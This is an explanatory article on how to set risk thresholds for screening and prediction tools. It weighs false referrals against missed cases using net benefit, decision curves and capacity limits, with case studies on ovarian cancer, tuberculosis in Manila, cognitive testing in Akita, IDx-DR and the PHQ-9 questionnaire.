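| Risk of 41% or more | 83% / 88% | 70 | 71 | 121 | 0.336 |
| Risk of 50% or more | 76% / 90% | 98 | 59 | 143 | 0.308 |
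| No one | 0% / 100% | 410 | 0 | 390 | 0 |

If the costs are right, using ADNEX with a threshold of 31% or higher is worse than ignoring it and operating on everyone. The model is the same in every row and ranks women by risk very well, so the poor results come from the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, which many people would pick by default, over 60 more women in every 1,000 die or become severely ill than at 6%.

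The choice between 6% and 10%, however, hardly matters. Near the best threshold, the benefit of finding extra cancers almost equals the harm from extra false positives. Small errors in the threshold therefore do little harm, which is reassuring when the costs are only rough estimates.

### Reading a decision curve

A planner who has not settled on the costs can calculate the tool's net benefit at many thresholds and plot the results, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. Vickers and Elkin introduced this plot, called a decision curve, in 2006. Two more lines show the net benefit of referring everyone and of referring no one. The line for referring no one is always at zero.

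Unlike in the table above, the weight given to false positives changes along the curve. At 6% a false positive counts for a sixteenth of a cancer found, and at 50% it counts for a whole one. These are some points on the curve for ADNEX, calculated from the same data:

| Threshold | False positives accepted per cancer found | Net benefit of ADNEX | Net benefit of referring everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
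| 6% | 16 | 0.387 | 0.373 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.378 | 0.344 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.352 | 0.263 |
| 31% | 2.2 | 0.321 | 0.145 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.253 | −0.180 |

You read the curve by finding the threshold on the horizontal axis that matches your own view of the costs and comparing the heights of the lines there. The tool is worth using at that threshold if its line is above both of the others. Choosing the threshold where the curve is highest is a mistake. The curve tends to fall from left to right simply because false positives count for more as the threshold rises, so its highest point is usually near a threshold of zero.

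Differences in height that look tiny can be converted into numbers of women. At 6%, ADNEX is 0.014 above the line for referring everyone, which is equivalent to finding 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra false positives. Multiplying the difference by 16 shows that it is also equivalent to sparing about 229 women per 1,000 an unnecessary operation without missing any more cancers.

The line for referring everyone crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence, which is 41% here. Without the tool, a doctor should refer everyone if the threshold is below 41% and no one if it is above. Van Calster and colleagues use this as a rough check on a proposed threshold. If doctors currently operate on all such patients, a sensible threshold is usually below the prevalence, and if they operate on none, it is usually above. In most screening programmes the alternative to the tool is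 to refer no one, so a threshold far below the prevalence suggests a mistake about the costs.

Cost curves, which come from computer science, plot a loss to keep low instead of a benefit to keep high. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* shows that one kind, the Brier curve, is closely related to the decision curve. Its formulas imply that

$$\text{Brier loss}=2(1-t)(\text{prevalence}-\text{net benefit})$$

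At any one threshold, the tool with the higher net benefit therefore has the lower loss, so both curves lead to the same choice of tool. But the factor 1 − *t* gives the curves different shapes. This is one reason the paper warns against comparing or adding up values from different thresholds on either curve unless there is a good argument for the weights.

Another kind of cost curve uses the threshold that had the lowest loss in the data for each ratio of costs, which can differ from the one the formula gives. In the separate validation study of 894 women, Van Calster and colleagues counted finding one cancer as worth nine false positives. The formula then gives a threshold of 10%, but the loss was lowest at 6% because ADNEX's estimates were too low for these women. The gap between this curve and the Brier curve shows how much recalibration would reduce the loss.

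A curve of this kind suits tools whose scores are not probabilities, since it depends only on how the scores rank patients. It also makes the tool look slightly better than it is, because the analyst picks each threshold already knowing who was ill. For calibrated risks, the decision curve seems the better choice, since clinicians can tell directly from the threshold how many false positives are considered acceptable to find one more case.

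### What the common statistical rules assume

Many researchers ignore the costs and choose the threshold that gives the best value of some statistic, but every such rule implies a judgement about costs.

Much software defaults to a threshold of 50%. By the formula, this is right only if *H* equals *B*, meaning that one false referral does as much harm as finding one case does good. Choosing the threshold with the fewest errors, and so the highest accuracy, makes the same assumption, and would also give 50% if the risks were perfectly calibrated. In the data of Wynants and colleagues, the fewest errors came at 31%, probably because ADNEX's estimates were somewhat low there too.

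The Youden index is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is highest where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, the point at which a small gain in sensitivity brings an equal loss of specificity. Putting a slope of 1 into the condition above gives *B*/*H* = (1 − π)/π, and for calibrated risks the threshold then equals the prevalence. For ADNEX, this makes finding a cancer worth only 1.4 false positives. In the invented programme, where the prevalence is 1%, it makes finding a case worth 99. The implied value of a case depends entirely on how rare the disease is, even though rarity does not make the disease any worse for the patient.

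The Youden index is still popular. *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* uses it to set a "balanced" threshold of 0.32 for an intensive care tool. If the tool's scores are calibrated, that amounts to accepting about two false alarms for each true one. Intensive care staff would find it easier to judge whether that ratio is acceptable than whether the threshold is "balanced".

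F1, a popular metric in machine learning, combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. It equals twice the number of cases found, divided by the sum of the number of people flagged and the number who have the disease. Correctly unflagged healthy people don't affect F1, so it would stay the same if a programme screened another million healthy people and flagged none of them.

Maximizing F1 also makes the threshold depend on how well the tool performs, not on the harm of a false referral. Flagging one more person with risk *p* adds, on average, 2*p* to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. The threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the tool can reach, which means a worse tool gets a lower threshold.

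In the invented programme, these rules lead to three different decisions. Choosing the higher Youden index means using threshold A (0.70, compared with 0.65 at B). Choosing the higher F1 means using B (0.21, compared with 0.08 at A). Minimising the number of errors means referring no one. None of the three calculations takes into account what happens to the people screened.

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures against two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that on average no set of wrong probabilities can score better than the correct ones. Second, it should either assess only statistical performance or properly account for the costs of errors, without mixing the two. In the published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), 17 measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither.

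Accuracy, the Youden index and all the other measures that count correct and incorrect classifications were improper at most thresholds that a clinic would want to use. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX to the 894 women, most of these summary measures got markedly worse, although the predicted risks matched the women's outcomes better. The review recommends that researchers always report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the disease.

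### When the costs are uncertain

Wynants and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the costs precisely, and that costs measured in one place or decade may not hold in another. This is another reason to ask for a range of thresholds, as they suggest, instead of a single one. For ADNEX, a cautious person might go as low as 1%, which means accepting 99 unnecessary operations to find one cancer. For a severe disease, the upper limit is rarely above 50%, since most people consider a missed case worse than a false positive.

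Van Calster and colleagues consulted clinicians in several countries and settled on risk thresholds of 5% to 40% for choosing between advanced and conservative surgery. At 5%, a clinician accepts 19 false positives for each cancer found, and at 40% only 1.5. In their validation study, ADNEX did better than operating on everyone or on no one across the whole range. Clinicians who disagree widely about how many false positives to accept can therefore agree that the model is worth using.

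Clinicians who weigh harm and benefit differently will favour different thresholds, but a hospital that wants a single policy has to choose one. It should base that choice on the average harm and the average benefit, rather than the midpoint of the thresholds. Suppose half the clinicians favour 5% and half favour 40%, which gives a midpoint of 22.5%. If they agree about the harm of unnecessary surgery, the first half put the benefit of finding a cancer at 19 times that harm and the second half put it at 1.5 times. The average benefit is 10.25 times the harm, so the threshold is 1/11.25, or about 9%. If they instead agree about the benefit and disagree about the harm, averaging the harm gives a threshold of about 26%. A hospital should therefore ask its clinicians which of the two values they disagree about before it averages anything.

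A range can also be too wide to help. In the earlier table, using a threshold of 41% when 6% is right leads to about 41 more deaths and severe illnesses per 1,000 women. When the range is this wide, the hospital would gain more from better evidence about surgical complications and delayed diagnosis than from more work on the model.

### When the risk is uncertain

The predicted risk can be wrong too. Dominitz and Manski suggest judging a decision by its regret, which is how much worse the result is than it would have been if the decision-maker had known the true risk. The minimax regret rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

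Suppose a doctor knows only that a woman with an ovarian tumour has a risk of cancer between 2% and 12%. With the ADNEX costs, operating would be a mistake if the true risk were 2%, and would raise her chance of death or severe illness by 3.3 percentage points. Not operating would be a mistake if the true risk were 12%, and would raise that chance by 5.2 points, so operating has the smaller maximum regret.

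Because regret grows in proportion to the distance between the true risk and the threshold, the doctor only needs to compare the midpoint of the range with the threshold. Here the midpoint is 7%, which is above the threshold of 5.9%, so the doctor should operate. A doctor who relied on a single estimate of 4% would have decided not to. If the doctor knows nothing about the risk, the midpoint is 50%, and the rule is to operate whenever *B* is greater than *H*.

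Minimax regret gives a lot of weight to extreme possibilities. A doctor with good reason to think the risk is probably near 4% would do better on average by acting on that estimate. The rule makes most sense when a tool is new to a population and nobody can say which part of the range is more likely.

Dominitz and Manski also tested whether the formula's threshold is still best when the prediction model is wrong. They simulated four groups of patients, tried nearly 200,000 combinations of true risks and recorded the largest regret, on a scale where 1 is the difference between perfect health and a state as bad as death. In one set of simulations, *H* equalled *B*, so the formula gave a threshold of 50%. With a logistic model that did not fit the true risks, the maximum regret was 0.31 at that threshold and 0.26 at 60%. With a perfect model, it was zero at 50% and 0.40 at 90%.

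The first result comes from allowing risk to rise and fall between groups in any pattern. When the researchers assumed that risk never falls from one group to the next, the logistic model's maximum regret at the formula's threshold dropped to 0.05, and no other threshold had a lower one. Most screening tools are probably closer to this second case, because people with higher scores usually have higher risks. The formula is therefore a good starting point even for an imperfect model, although a programme should check how many people just above and just below the threshold turn out to have the disease.

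### Learning a threshold from what doctors do

When costs are hard to measure, another option is to look at what doctors already do. Their decisions presumably reflect benefits, harms, money and patients' preferences, even if nobody has written these down.

Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, estimated a threshold for statins, which lower the risk of heart attacks and strokes, from doctors' prescribing. They calculated ten-year risk for 4,705 patients at Stanford and fitted a curve to the chance of a prescription at each level of risk. The curve reached 50% at a risk of 23.0%, which they interpret as the point where doctors are indifferent between prescribing and not prescribing. They also report that the chance of a prescription equals the overall rate of 22.2% at a risk of 3.6%, but acknowledge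 that this figure has no basis in decision theory.

The first figure, 23%, is close to the 20% at which guidelines classify a patient as high-risk, and it barely changed in a later group of 23,291 patients. But half of the patients who got a statin had a risk of about 6% or less, so 23% is very unlikely to be the threshold Stanford's doctors used. A more likely explanation is that their decisions depended only loosely on this risk score. The curve would then rise slowly and reach 50% at a risk far higher than most patients have. Patel and colleagues warn that doctors' practices may be out of date or unfair to some groups, and that a tool with a threshold learned from those practices would make them permanent. They recommend learned thresholds mainly for showing how far a proposed threshold departs from current practice.

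Doctors' intuitive thresholds can also differ from the ones at which they actually treat, according to evidence cited in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap of this kind when comparing several ways of setting a threshold for giving hospital patients a drug to prevent blood clots. The study used the records of 47,889 patients in ten American hospitals and a survey of 214 doctors.

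| Method | Threshold (risk of a clot) | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any net benefit to health, ignoring money | 0.3% | 100% |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35% |
| Cost-effective at $100,000 per quality-adjusted life year | 1.0% | 30% |
| Half of patients get the drug in practice | 1.25% | 26% |
| Cut-off of an older points score | 1.5% | 19% |
| Doctors' stated view of "high risk" | about 5% | under 4% |

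The first and third rows show how much financial cost can affect the decision. On health grounds alone, every patient should get the drug, but including the cost reduces the share to 30%. Lowering the threshold from 0.9% to 0.3% would mean treating 1,035 more patients to prevent one more clot or major bleed.

The Youden index gives a threshold very close to the cost-effective one, but this is almost certainly a coincidence. The index leads to a threshold near the prevalence of clots, which was about 1.0% in these patients. In a hospital where clots were twice as common, it would give a threshold of roughly 2%, even with the same drug at the same price.

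The figure from practice is also doubtful. Doctors gave the drug to 61% of all patients, but only 26% of patients had a risk of 1.25% or more. If doctors had treated a larger share of patients as risk rose, reaching half at 1.25%, they would have treated fewer than half of the 74% of patients below that risk. Even if they had treated everyone else, the total could not have been more than 63%, and if the share had risen smoothly, the total would have been well below that. The numbers fit better if patients at higher risk got the drug less often, in which case 1.25% is not a treatment threshold.

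Mittman and colleagues suggest that guidelines should state a range of thresholds, and most of their methods gave a threshold between 0.9% and 1.5%. Even within this range, lowering the threshold from 1.5% to 0.9% would nearly double the share of patients classed as high-risk, from 19% to 35%.

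## Setting a threshold when follow-up is limited or a minimum accuracy is required

A programme may be unable to use the threshold it would choose by weighing missed cases against false referrals. The clinic may have too few appointments for everyone above it, or a regulator may require a minimum sensitivity. In practice, programmes probably set thresholds more often to meet one of these constraints than to balance the two kinds of error.

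In bowel cancer screening, the choice of threshold can depend heavily on follow-up capacity. Many countries use the faecal immunochemical test (FIT), which measures blood in a stool sample, and offer a colonoscopy to people whose result is above a threshold. According to *Variation in diagnostic performance of fecal immunochemical test (FIT)*, thresholds range from 8.5 micrograms per gram in Belgium to 120 in the UK, and the differences essentially reflect how many colonoscopies each health system can do. England is now lowering its threshold from 120 to 80, which NHS England (2026) says will mean 35% more screening colonoscopies a year. The UK National Screening Committee considers 20 the best threshold but, according to Cancer Research UK, recommends working towards it over time, with careful planning for capacity.

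### Filling the available places

A programme can set a threshold by capacity without knowing the costs. If it screens *N* people and can test *K* of them, it refers the *K* people with the highest scores, and the threshold is the lowest score among them. The Stop TB Partnership's training module *Introduction to Threshold Selection* gives an example with 15 people, three of whom have tuberculosis. At a threshold of 75, one diagnostic test finds one case. At 50, three tests find two cases, and at 35, seven tests find all three.

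Only the order of the scores matters here, so the tool does not have to be calibrated. A programme with *K* follow-up places should choose the tool with the most cases among its *K* highest-scoring people. This may not be the tool with the highest AUC, because AUC also depends on how well a tool ranks people far below the threshold.

Most programmes screen people over many months, so they cannot rank everyone at once and have to set the threshold in advance from past scores. The number of referrals then varies from day to day. A threshold that exactly fills the clinic on an average day will overfill it about half the time, so it is wise to leave some spare capacity. Programmes may also be unable to correct the threshold quickly. The Stop TB Partnership notes that only the manufacturer can change it in tuberculosis software.

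If a programme refers more people than the clinic can test, a waiting list forms, and people with high scores wait behind people with low ones. Biz, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) included this delay in an economic model of patients with symptoms, in *Cost-Effectiveness Of Quantitative Fecal Immunochemical Tests For Detecting Suspected Colorectal Cancer*. They assumed that the wait for a colonoscopy grows in proportion to the number of people referred. Under that assumption, a lower threshold finds more cancers but delays the diagnosis of those that a higher threshold would also have found.

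### When capacity and costs disagree

A programme should work out both the cost-based threshold and the capacity-based one, and use whichever is higher.

In the invented programme, threshold A needs 2,070 appointments and threshold B needs 565. Suppose a false referral does 1 unit of harm and finding a case is worth 100 units. The lower threshold, A, is then the better choice, but a clinic with only 565 appointments has to use B. With 1,505 more appointments it could move to A, which would find 20 more cases (worth 2,000 units) and add 1,485 false referrals. The net gain of 515 units is a weak argument for adding capacity here, because it is only about a third of a unit per extra appointment, compared with 11.5 units for each of the first 565.

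If finding a case is worth only 50 units, moving from B to A would do a net harm of 485 units, so the programme should stay at B even if the clinic has 2,070 appointments. The other 1,505 should stay empty or go to patients with symptoms, because an open appointment does not make a referral any better for someone whose risk is too low to justify it. The one exception is when the threshold takes money into account. If the clinic has already paid for staff and equipment that would otherwise stand idle, an extra test costs less, and the threshold should be somewhat lower.

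Limited colonoscopy capacity keeps the threshold for English bowel screening well above the level the screening committee considers best. *Risk factors and clinical consequences of interval cancers* estimates that, in a programme with a threshold of 80 micrograms of blood per gram of stool, lowering it to 30 would reduce missed cancers by 28% and require about 48 more colonoscopies a week. A health service can compare that with other uses of the money. Even with unlimited capacity, a lower threshold would still miss many cancers. Of 257 patients diagnosed with cancer within two years of a negative result, only 121 had at least 10 micrograms per gram, so a threshold of 10 would have missed the other 136.

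### Tuberculosis screening in Manila

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a project run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) set its threshold and changed it twice. MSF took a mobile X-ray unit around Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila, and screened people aged 15 or older who came to it. From late 2022, software called CAD4TB scored each X-ray from 0 to 100. People who scored above the threshold or had symptoms gave a sputum sample for Xpert, a molecular test for tuberculosis.

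The team based its first threshold on its radiologists' referral rate before the software arrived, which was 224 of 641 people, or 35%. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays. The 224th-highest score was 27.03, so a threshold of 27.03 would have referred the same share of people. The team expected this to keep sensitivity about the same and to make the software easier for staff to accept. However, matching the referral rate doesn't guarantee the same sensitivity, because the software may refer a different 224 people, with more or fewer cases among them. To be cautious, the team started slightly lower, at 25.

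The laboratory could take 30 of the software's referrals a day, and the unit screened up to 87 people a day, so the referral rate could not go above 30/87, or about 35%. The team expected a threshold of 25 to reach or exceed this limit, so the project bought another Xpert machine and hired a technician. It later bought one more machine and hired one more technician.

Even a rate of exactly 35% would produce more than 30 referrals on about half of the days with 87 people. To stay within 30 on 19 such days out of 20, the average rate would have to be about 27%.

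| Threshold | People screened | Referred because of their score | Positive Xpert tests | Cases per 100 people screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (first two weeks) | 88 | 33 (37.5%) | 2 of 32 (6%) | 2.3 |
| 28 (next eight months) | 7,994 | 2,608 (32.6%) | 392 of 2,585 (15%) | 4.9 |
| 32 (July to October 2023) | 5,658 | 1,396 (24.7%) | 239 of 1,377 (17%) | 4.2 |

(The three rows add up to 13,740 people, although Carnimeo and colleagues give a total of 14,739. The number of cases, 633, matches.)

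The team raised the threshold from 25 to 28 because the referral rate in the first two weeks was above the limit, and at 28 it would have been 33%. This was weak evidence because, with only 88 people, the true rate at 25 could have been anywhere from about 28% to 48%, and 33 referrals in two weeks is barely more than the laboratory could handle in a day. But the decision turned out well, and the rate stayed between 32% and 34% over the following months.

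The team raised the threshold from 28 to 32 for a different reason, since the referral rate was already within the limit. Xpert testing had found tuberculosis in only 7 of 473 people with scores from 28 to 31 (1.5%), compared with 12 of 347 with scores from 32 to 35 (3.5%). Staff had at first resisted any loss of sensitivity, but these figures helped persuade them to accept some. The next table uses the team's data from before the change to show what effect higher thresholds would have had.

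| Change of threshold | Xpert tests saved | Cases missed | Tests saved per case missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 57 |
| From 32 to 40 | 561 | 19 | 30 |
| From 40 to 60 | 616 | 62 | 10 |

The manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60 would have missed 88 of 340 tuberculosis cases (26%), which the team considered unacceptable. The true share missed would be higher, because the 340 do not include people with tuberculosis who scored below 28.

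A sputum test does almost no physical harm, so on health grounds alone, 57 tests seem worth doing to find one case of a deadly infectious disease. The argument for a threshold of 32 therefore depends on what else the laboratory could do with the tests. A health department official told the researchers that its machines served 44 health centres in six districts. Samples from patients with symptoms at those centres would probably have been positive more often than one time in 57. Speed also mattered because many people in Tondo move around for work, and staff feared losing patients if results came back late.

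After the change, the share of screened people with confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The higher threshold explains very little of this, because missing 2% of cases would have lowered the share only to 4.8%. The rest of the fall may be due to chance, or the unit may have visited neighbourhoods with less tuberculosis.

### Cognitive testing in northern Japan

Manila's laboratory had almost enough capacity for a threshold that missed few of the known cases. In Akita, a rural prefecture in northern Japan, capacity falls much further short of need. Kodama, Ohnuma and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures*, built a model to decide which people aged 65 or older should take a 20-minute cognitive test after a routine health check. The model estimates the risk of mild cognitive impairment, a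 state between normal ageing and dementia, from information such as walking speed, age and years of education. Its AUC was a modest 0.72, but its predicted risks were well calibrated.

The model was tested on 795 people, about as many as attend a typical municipal check-up, and 227 of them had mild cognitive impairment. The number of referrals in the first row and all of the last column are calculated from the test results.

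| Threshold | People referred | Cases found | Cases missed | Cases found by picking the same number at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92 | 61 | 166 | 26 |
| 32.1% | 308 | 137 | 90 | 88 |
| 16.9% | 600 | 203 | 24 | 171 |
| Test everyone | 795 | 227 | 0 | 227 |

Most of the municipalities can afford 300 to 350 cognitive tests per check-up cycle. Of the thresholds that Kodama and colleagues compared, 32.1% makes the best use of those tests, though it misses 40% of cases. They chose it because it maximised the Youden index in the training data, so its fit with capacity is a coincidence.

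Whether to add testing capacity depends on how much people gain from learning that they have mild cognitive impairment. Going from 308 to 600 tests would take about 97 more hours of staff time and find 66 more cases, with 3.4 unnecessary tests for each extra case. Going from 600 to everyone would find the last 24 cases, with about seven unnecessary tests for each. Because the tests are short, a municipality might accept that ratio, and it would then need no model. But Kodama and colleagues mention that an American expert panel is unsure whether screening all older people without symptoms does more good than harm. If people gain almost nothing from learning that they have the condition, even the staff time for the existing 308 tests should go to something else.

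Kodama and colleagues would accept missing 40% of cases only if the municipality repeats the check every year, so that it can find the missed people later. Two rounds would likely find fewer than the 84% of cases expected if each year's misses were independent, because the model would be scoring the same people on much the same information. Education rarely changes after 65 and walking speed usually changes slowly, so someone the model misses this year is likely to get a similar score next year.

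They also advise municipalities with fewer places not to use the model at all, because below a threshold of about 15% it is no better than testing everyone. This seems backwards. Fewer places mean a higher threshold, and on their decision curve the model is the better choice at every threshold from 15% to 60%. A municipality with only 92 places would find 61 cases with the model and about 26 without it. It would still miss most cases, but it would gain more from each test than a municipality with more places.

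### Minimum accuracy targets

Some screening programmes must meet accuracy targets set by someone else, usually a minimum sensitivity and often a minimum specificity as well. The programme finds the highest threshold that still gives the required sensitivity, then checks whether the specificity at that threshold is high enough. If it is not, no threshold meets both minimums, and the programme needs a better tool.

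WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) sets such pairs for companies that are developing new tests:

| Type of test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Used alone | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| Used together with a second screening test | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| Used alone where existing screening does not reach | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |

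The numbers come from a model with two main requirements. Screening and diagnosis together should find at least 60% of the tuberculosis in the population, and at least 5% of the people referred for a diagnostic test should have the disease. The 5% matters because researchers have evaluated the diagnostic tests in groups where tuberculosis is about that common. The minimum values are for populations with a prevalence as low as 1%, and the optimal values are for a prevalence as low as 0.25%. At 0.1%, no test in the model could meet the requirements.

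In a population of 10,000 with a prevalence of 1%, a test used alone with a sensitivity of 90% finds 90 of the 100 cases. For these to be at least 5% of referrals, there can be at most 1,710 false referrals, which requires a specificity of at least 82.7%. WHO evidently rounded this down to 80%. Threshold A in the invented programme has exactly the minimum sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 80%, and 4.3% of the people it refers have the disease.

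A test of the last type that only just meets the minimum misses at least 40% of cases. WHO relaxed its own rule to include this type, accepting that it would lead to a diagnosis in only half of all cases, because a cheap, portable test could still help in places that have no screening now. Lunit, from the South African X-ray study, falls well short of the minimum specificity for a test used alone, but it comes very close to what WHO wants from a test used with a second one. WHO calls the criteria "indicative rather than absolute".

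A regulator deciding whether to let a product onto the market needs a firmer standard. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first medical AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinal damage at ten American primary care practices.

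The investigators discussed the goals with the FDA beforehand and set them at a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%. They also fixed the threshold in advance, and an outside company locked the system so that its maker, which funded the trial, could not touch it. The results for the 819 people with complete data were:

| | Goal | Result (95% confidence interval) | Value the trial had to rule out |
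|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) | Below 75% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) | Below 77.5% |

The last column shows the statistical test that the system had to pass, which is easier to meet than the headline goals. The trial gives good evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75%, but it does not rule out a value slightly below 85%. The investigators say that the goals reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. They do not derive the goals from the harm of a missed case or a false referral.

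They do explain why they consider sensitivity a matter of patient safety. An eye specialist examines everyone the system refers, so a false referral should not lead to unnecessary treatment, but a missed patient may lose sight. A single sensitivity figure does not show how severe the missed cases were. The system missed 25 of 198 people with more than mild damage, but only one of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening damage.

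It also leaves out people who get no result. In the trial, staff could retake poor photographs and use eye drops to widen the pupils, and the system gave a result for 96% of people whose reference images experts could grade. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital, where staff did not use eye drops and could not retake photographs the system had rejected. Only 63% of these patients got a result. An accuracy target therefore also needs a target for the share of people the tool can assess, which the American trial had.

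### The price of a fixed sensitivity

The main objection to requiring a minimum sensitivity is that it sets no limit on false referrals. Any tool, even one that assigns scores at random, can reach 90% sensitivity if its threshold is low enough.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) come close to this extreme in *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus*. Their model uses 21 self-reported answers about age, family history, symptoms and habits to estimate whether someone has diabetes. Its AUC was 0.55, barely better than chance. They required a sensitivity of at least 90%, used the training data to choose a threshold of 0.46, and tested it on 376 other people, of whom 150 had diabetes. The sensitivity was 92.7% and the specificity 11.1%. The model flagged 139 of the people with diabetes and 201 of those without, so it would send 340 of the 376, about nine in ten, for a blood test.

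Of the remaining 36 people, 11 had diabetes, so this was not a safe group to leave untested. Using the model instead of testing everyone would avoid 25 unnecessary blood tests and miss 11 cases. That is worthwhile only if finding a case of diabetes is worth less than 2.3 unnecessary blood tests, and few doctors or patients would value it so little.

A missed case carries a higher clinical risk than a false positive, which a blood test can correct. Zhang and colleagues use this to defend the threshold, but it is an argument for giving everyone the blood test. Testing everyone also does best at the low risk thresholds where they suggest the model may be useful. If finding a case is worth four unnecessary tests, testing everyone has a net benefit of 0.249, compared with 0.236 for the model's referrals.

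Very different tools can have almost the same sensitivity:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of people referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO's minimum for a tuberculosis test used alone, at 1% prevalence | 90% | 80% | 21% |
| Cognitive impairment model at its lowest threshold | 89% | 30% | 75% |
| Diabetes model | 93% | 11% | 90% |

A programme that picked people at random would find the same share of cases as the share of people it referred. Subtracting the last column from the first therefore gives each tool's improvement over random selection, which is 69 percentage points for a test that just meets WHO's minimum, 14 for the cognitive impairment model and 2 for the diabetes model.

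When follow-up places are limited, requiring a high sensitivity can reduce the number of cases found. Suppose a municipality in Akita has 300 cognitive tests to give and must find about 90% of cases among the people it screens. It could meet this target by running the model on only 400 of its 800 attendees and referring 300 of them, which would find about 102 cases. Cases among the 400 people it did not screen would not count against the target. Running the model on all 800 and referring the 300 with the highest scores would find over 130 cases, although the sensitivity would be only about 60%. The smaller programme would, however, give fewer people with the condition a false all-clear.

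### Why regulators still use targets

A regulator approves a product for thousands of clinics, which differ in their waiting lists, their costs and how their patients feel about each kind of error. Since the regulator cannot work out a threshold for each clinic, it can set a minimum accuracy in advance and check that the product meets it in one trial with a locked threshold. This also stops a company from trying many thresholds on the trial data and reporting the one with the best results.

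Accuracy targets guard against tools that miss too many cases. In Akita, the default threshold of 50% would have missed 73% of cases. In Manila, the manufacturer's recommended threshold would have missed at least 26%. A minimum sensitivity of 80% would have ruled out both, without anyone having to agree on how much weight to give a missed case. This protection is useful because managers see every day the waiting list that false referrals create but may never hear about missed cases, so there is usually pressure to raise the threshold.

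In its guidance, WHO asks each tuberculosis programme to choose a sensitivity target that suits its setting, and then to use local data to find the threshold that meets it (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*).

These are good reasons for a minimum sensitivity, but they don't justify setting one without a minimum specificity or a maximum referral rate. The diabetes model would fail every pair of minimums in WHO's profiles and would have failed the IDx-DR trial. A tool that can meet both minimums in a pair can usually do so over a range of thresholds, and a programme can choose among them by cost and capacity. If its capacity allows only a threshold above that range, the programme should either find more follow-up places or say openly what share of cases it expects to miss.

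## Estimating accuracy at the chosen threshold

A programme can estimate what share of cases it will miss only if someone has measured the tool's sensitivity at the programme's threshold. The measured figure is often too high, either because researchers tested the threshold on the same people they used to choose it, or because nobody checked whether unflagged people had the condition.

### Why a threshold looks better on the data used to choose it

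Suppose researchers give a depression questionnaire to 100 people, 10 of whom have depression, and calculate sensitivity and specificity at every possible threshold. Each person with depression accounts for 10 percentage points of sensitivity, so if one of them happens to score 8 instead of 7, a different threshold can look best. If the researchers then report the threshold with the best result, that result is probably partly due to chance, and the threshold would probably be less accurate in another 100 people.

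Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. The questionnaire (PHQ-9) has nine questions and gives a score from 0 to 27. The researchers combined data on 44,503 people from 100 studies, including 4,541 people who had major depression according to a diagnostic interview, and treated them as a complete population. In this population, a threshold of 8 had the highest Youden index, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. The researchers then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, treated each sample as a separate study, and picked the threshold with the highest Youden index in each.

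In samples of 100 people, the chosen thresholds ranged from 2 to 21. Only 17% of these samples produced the correct threshold of 8, and fewer than half produced a threshold between 7 and 9. In samples of 1,000, the thresholds still ranged from 5 to 11, and a third of the samples produced 8. The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, compared with the accuracy of a threshold of 8 in the whole population.

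| People per sample | Sensitivity, using each sample's best threshold | Specificity, using each sample's best threshold | Sensitivity, always using 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

When every sample used a threshold of 8, the average error almost disappeared, even with only 100 people per sample. Small samples therefore make accuracy estimates vary more, but choosing the best threshold for each sample makes them too high on average.

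Selecting the threshold biases sensitivity more than specificity because sensitivity is estimated from fewer people and so varies more by chance. With about 10 cases and 90 healthy people, the standard deviation due to chance alone at a fixed threshold is about 13 percentage points for sensitivity and 4 for specificity.

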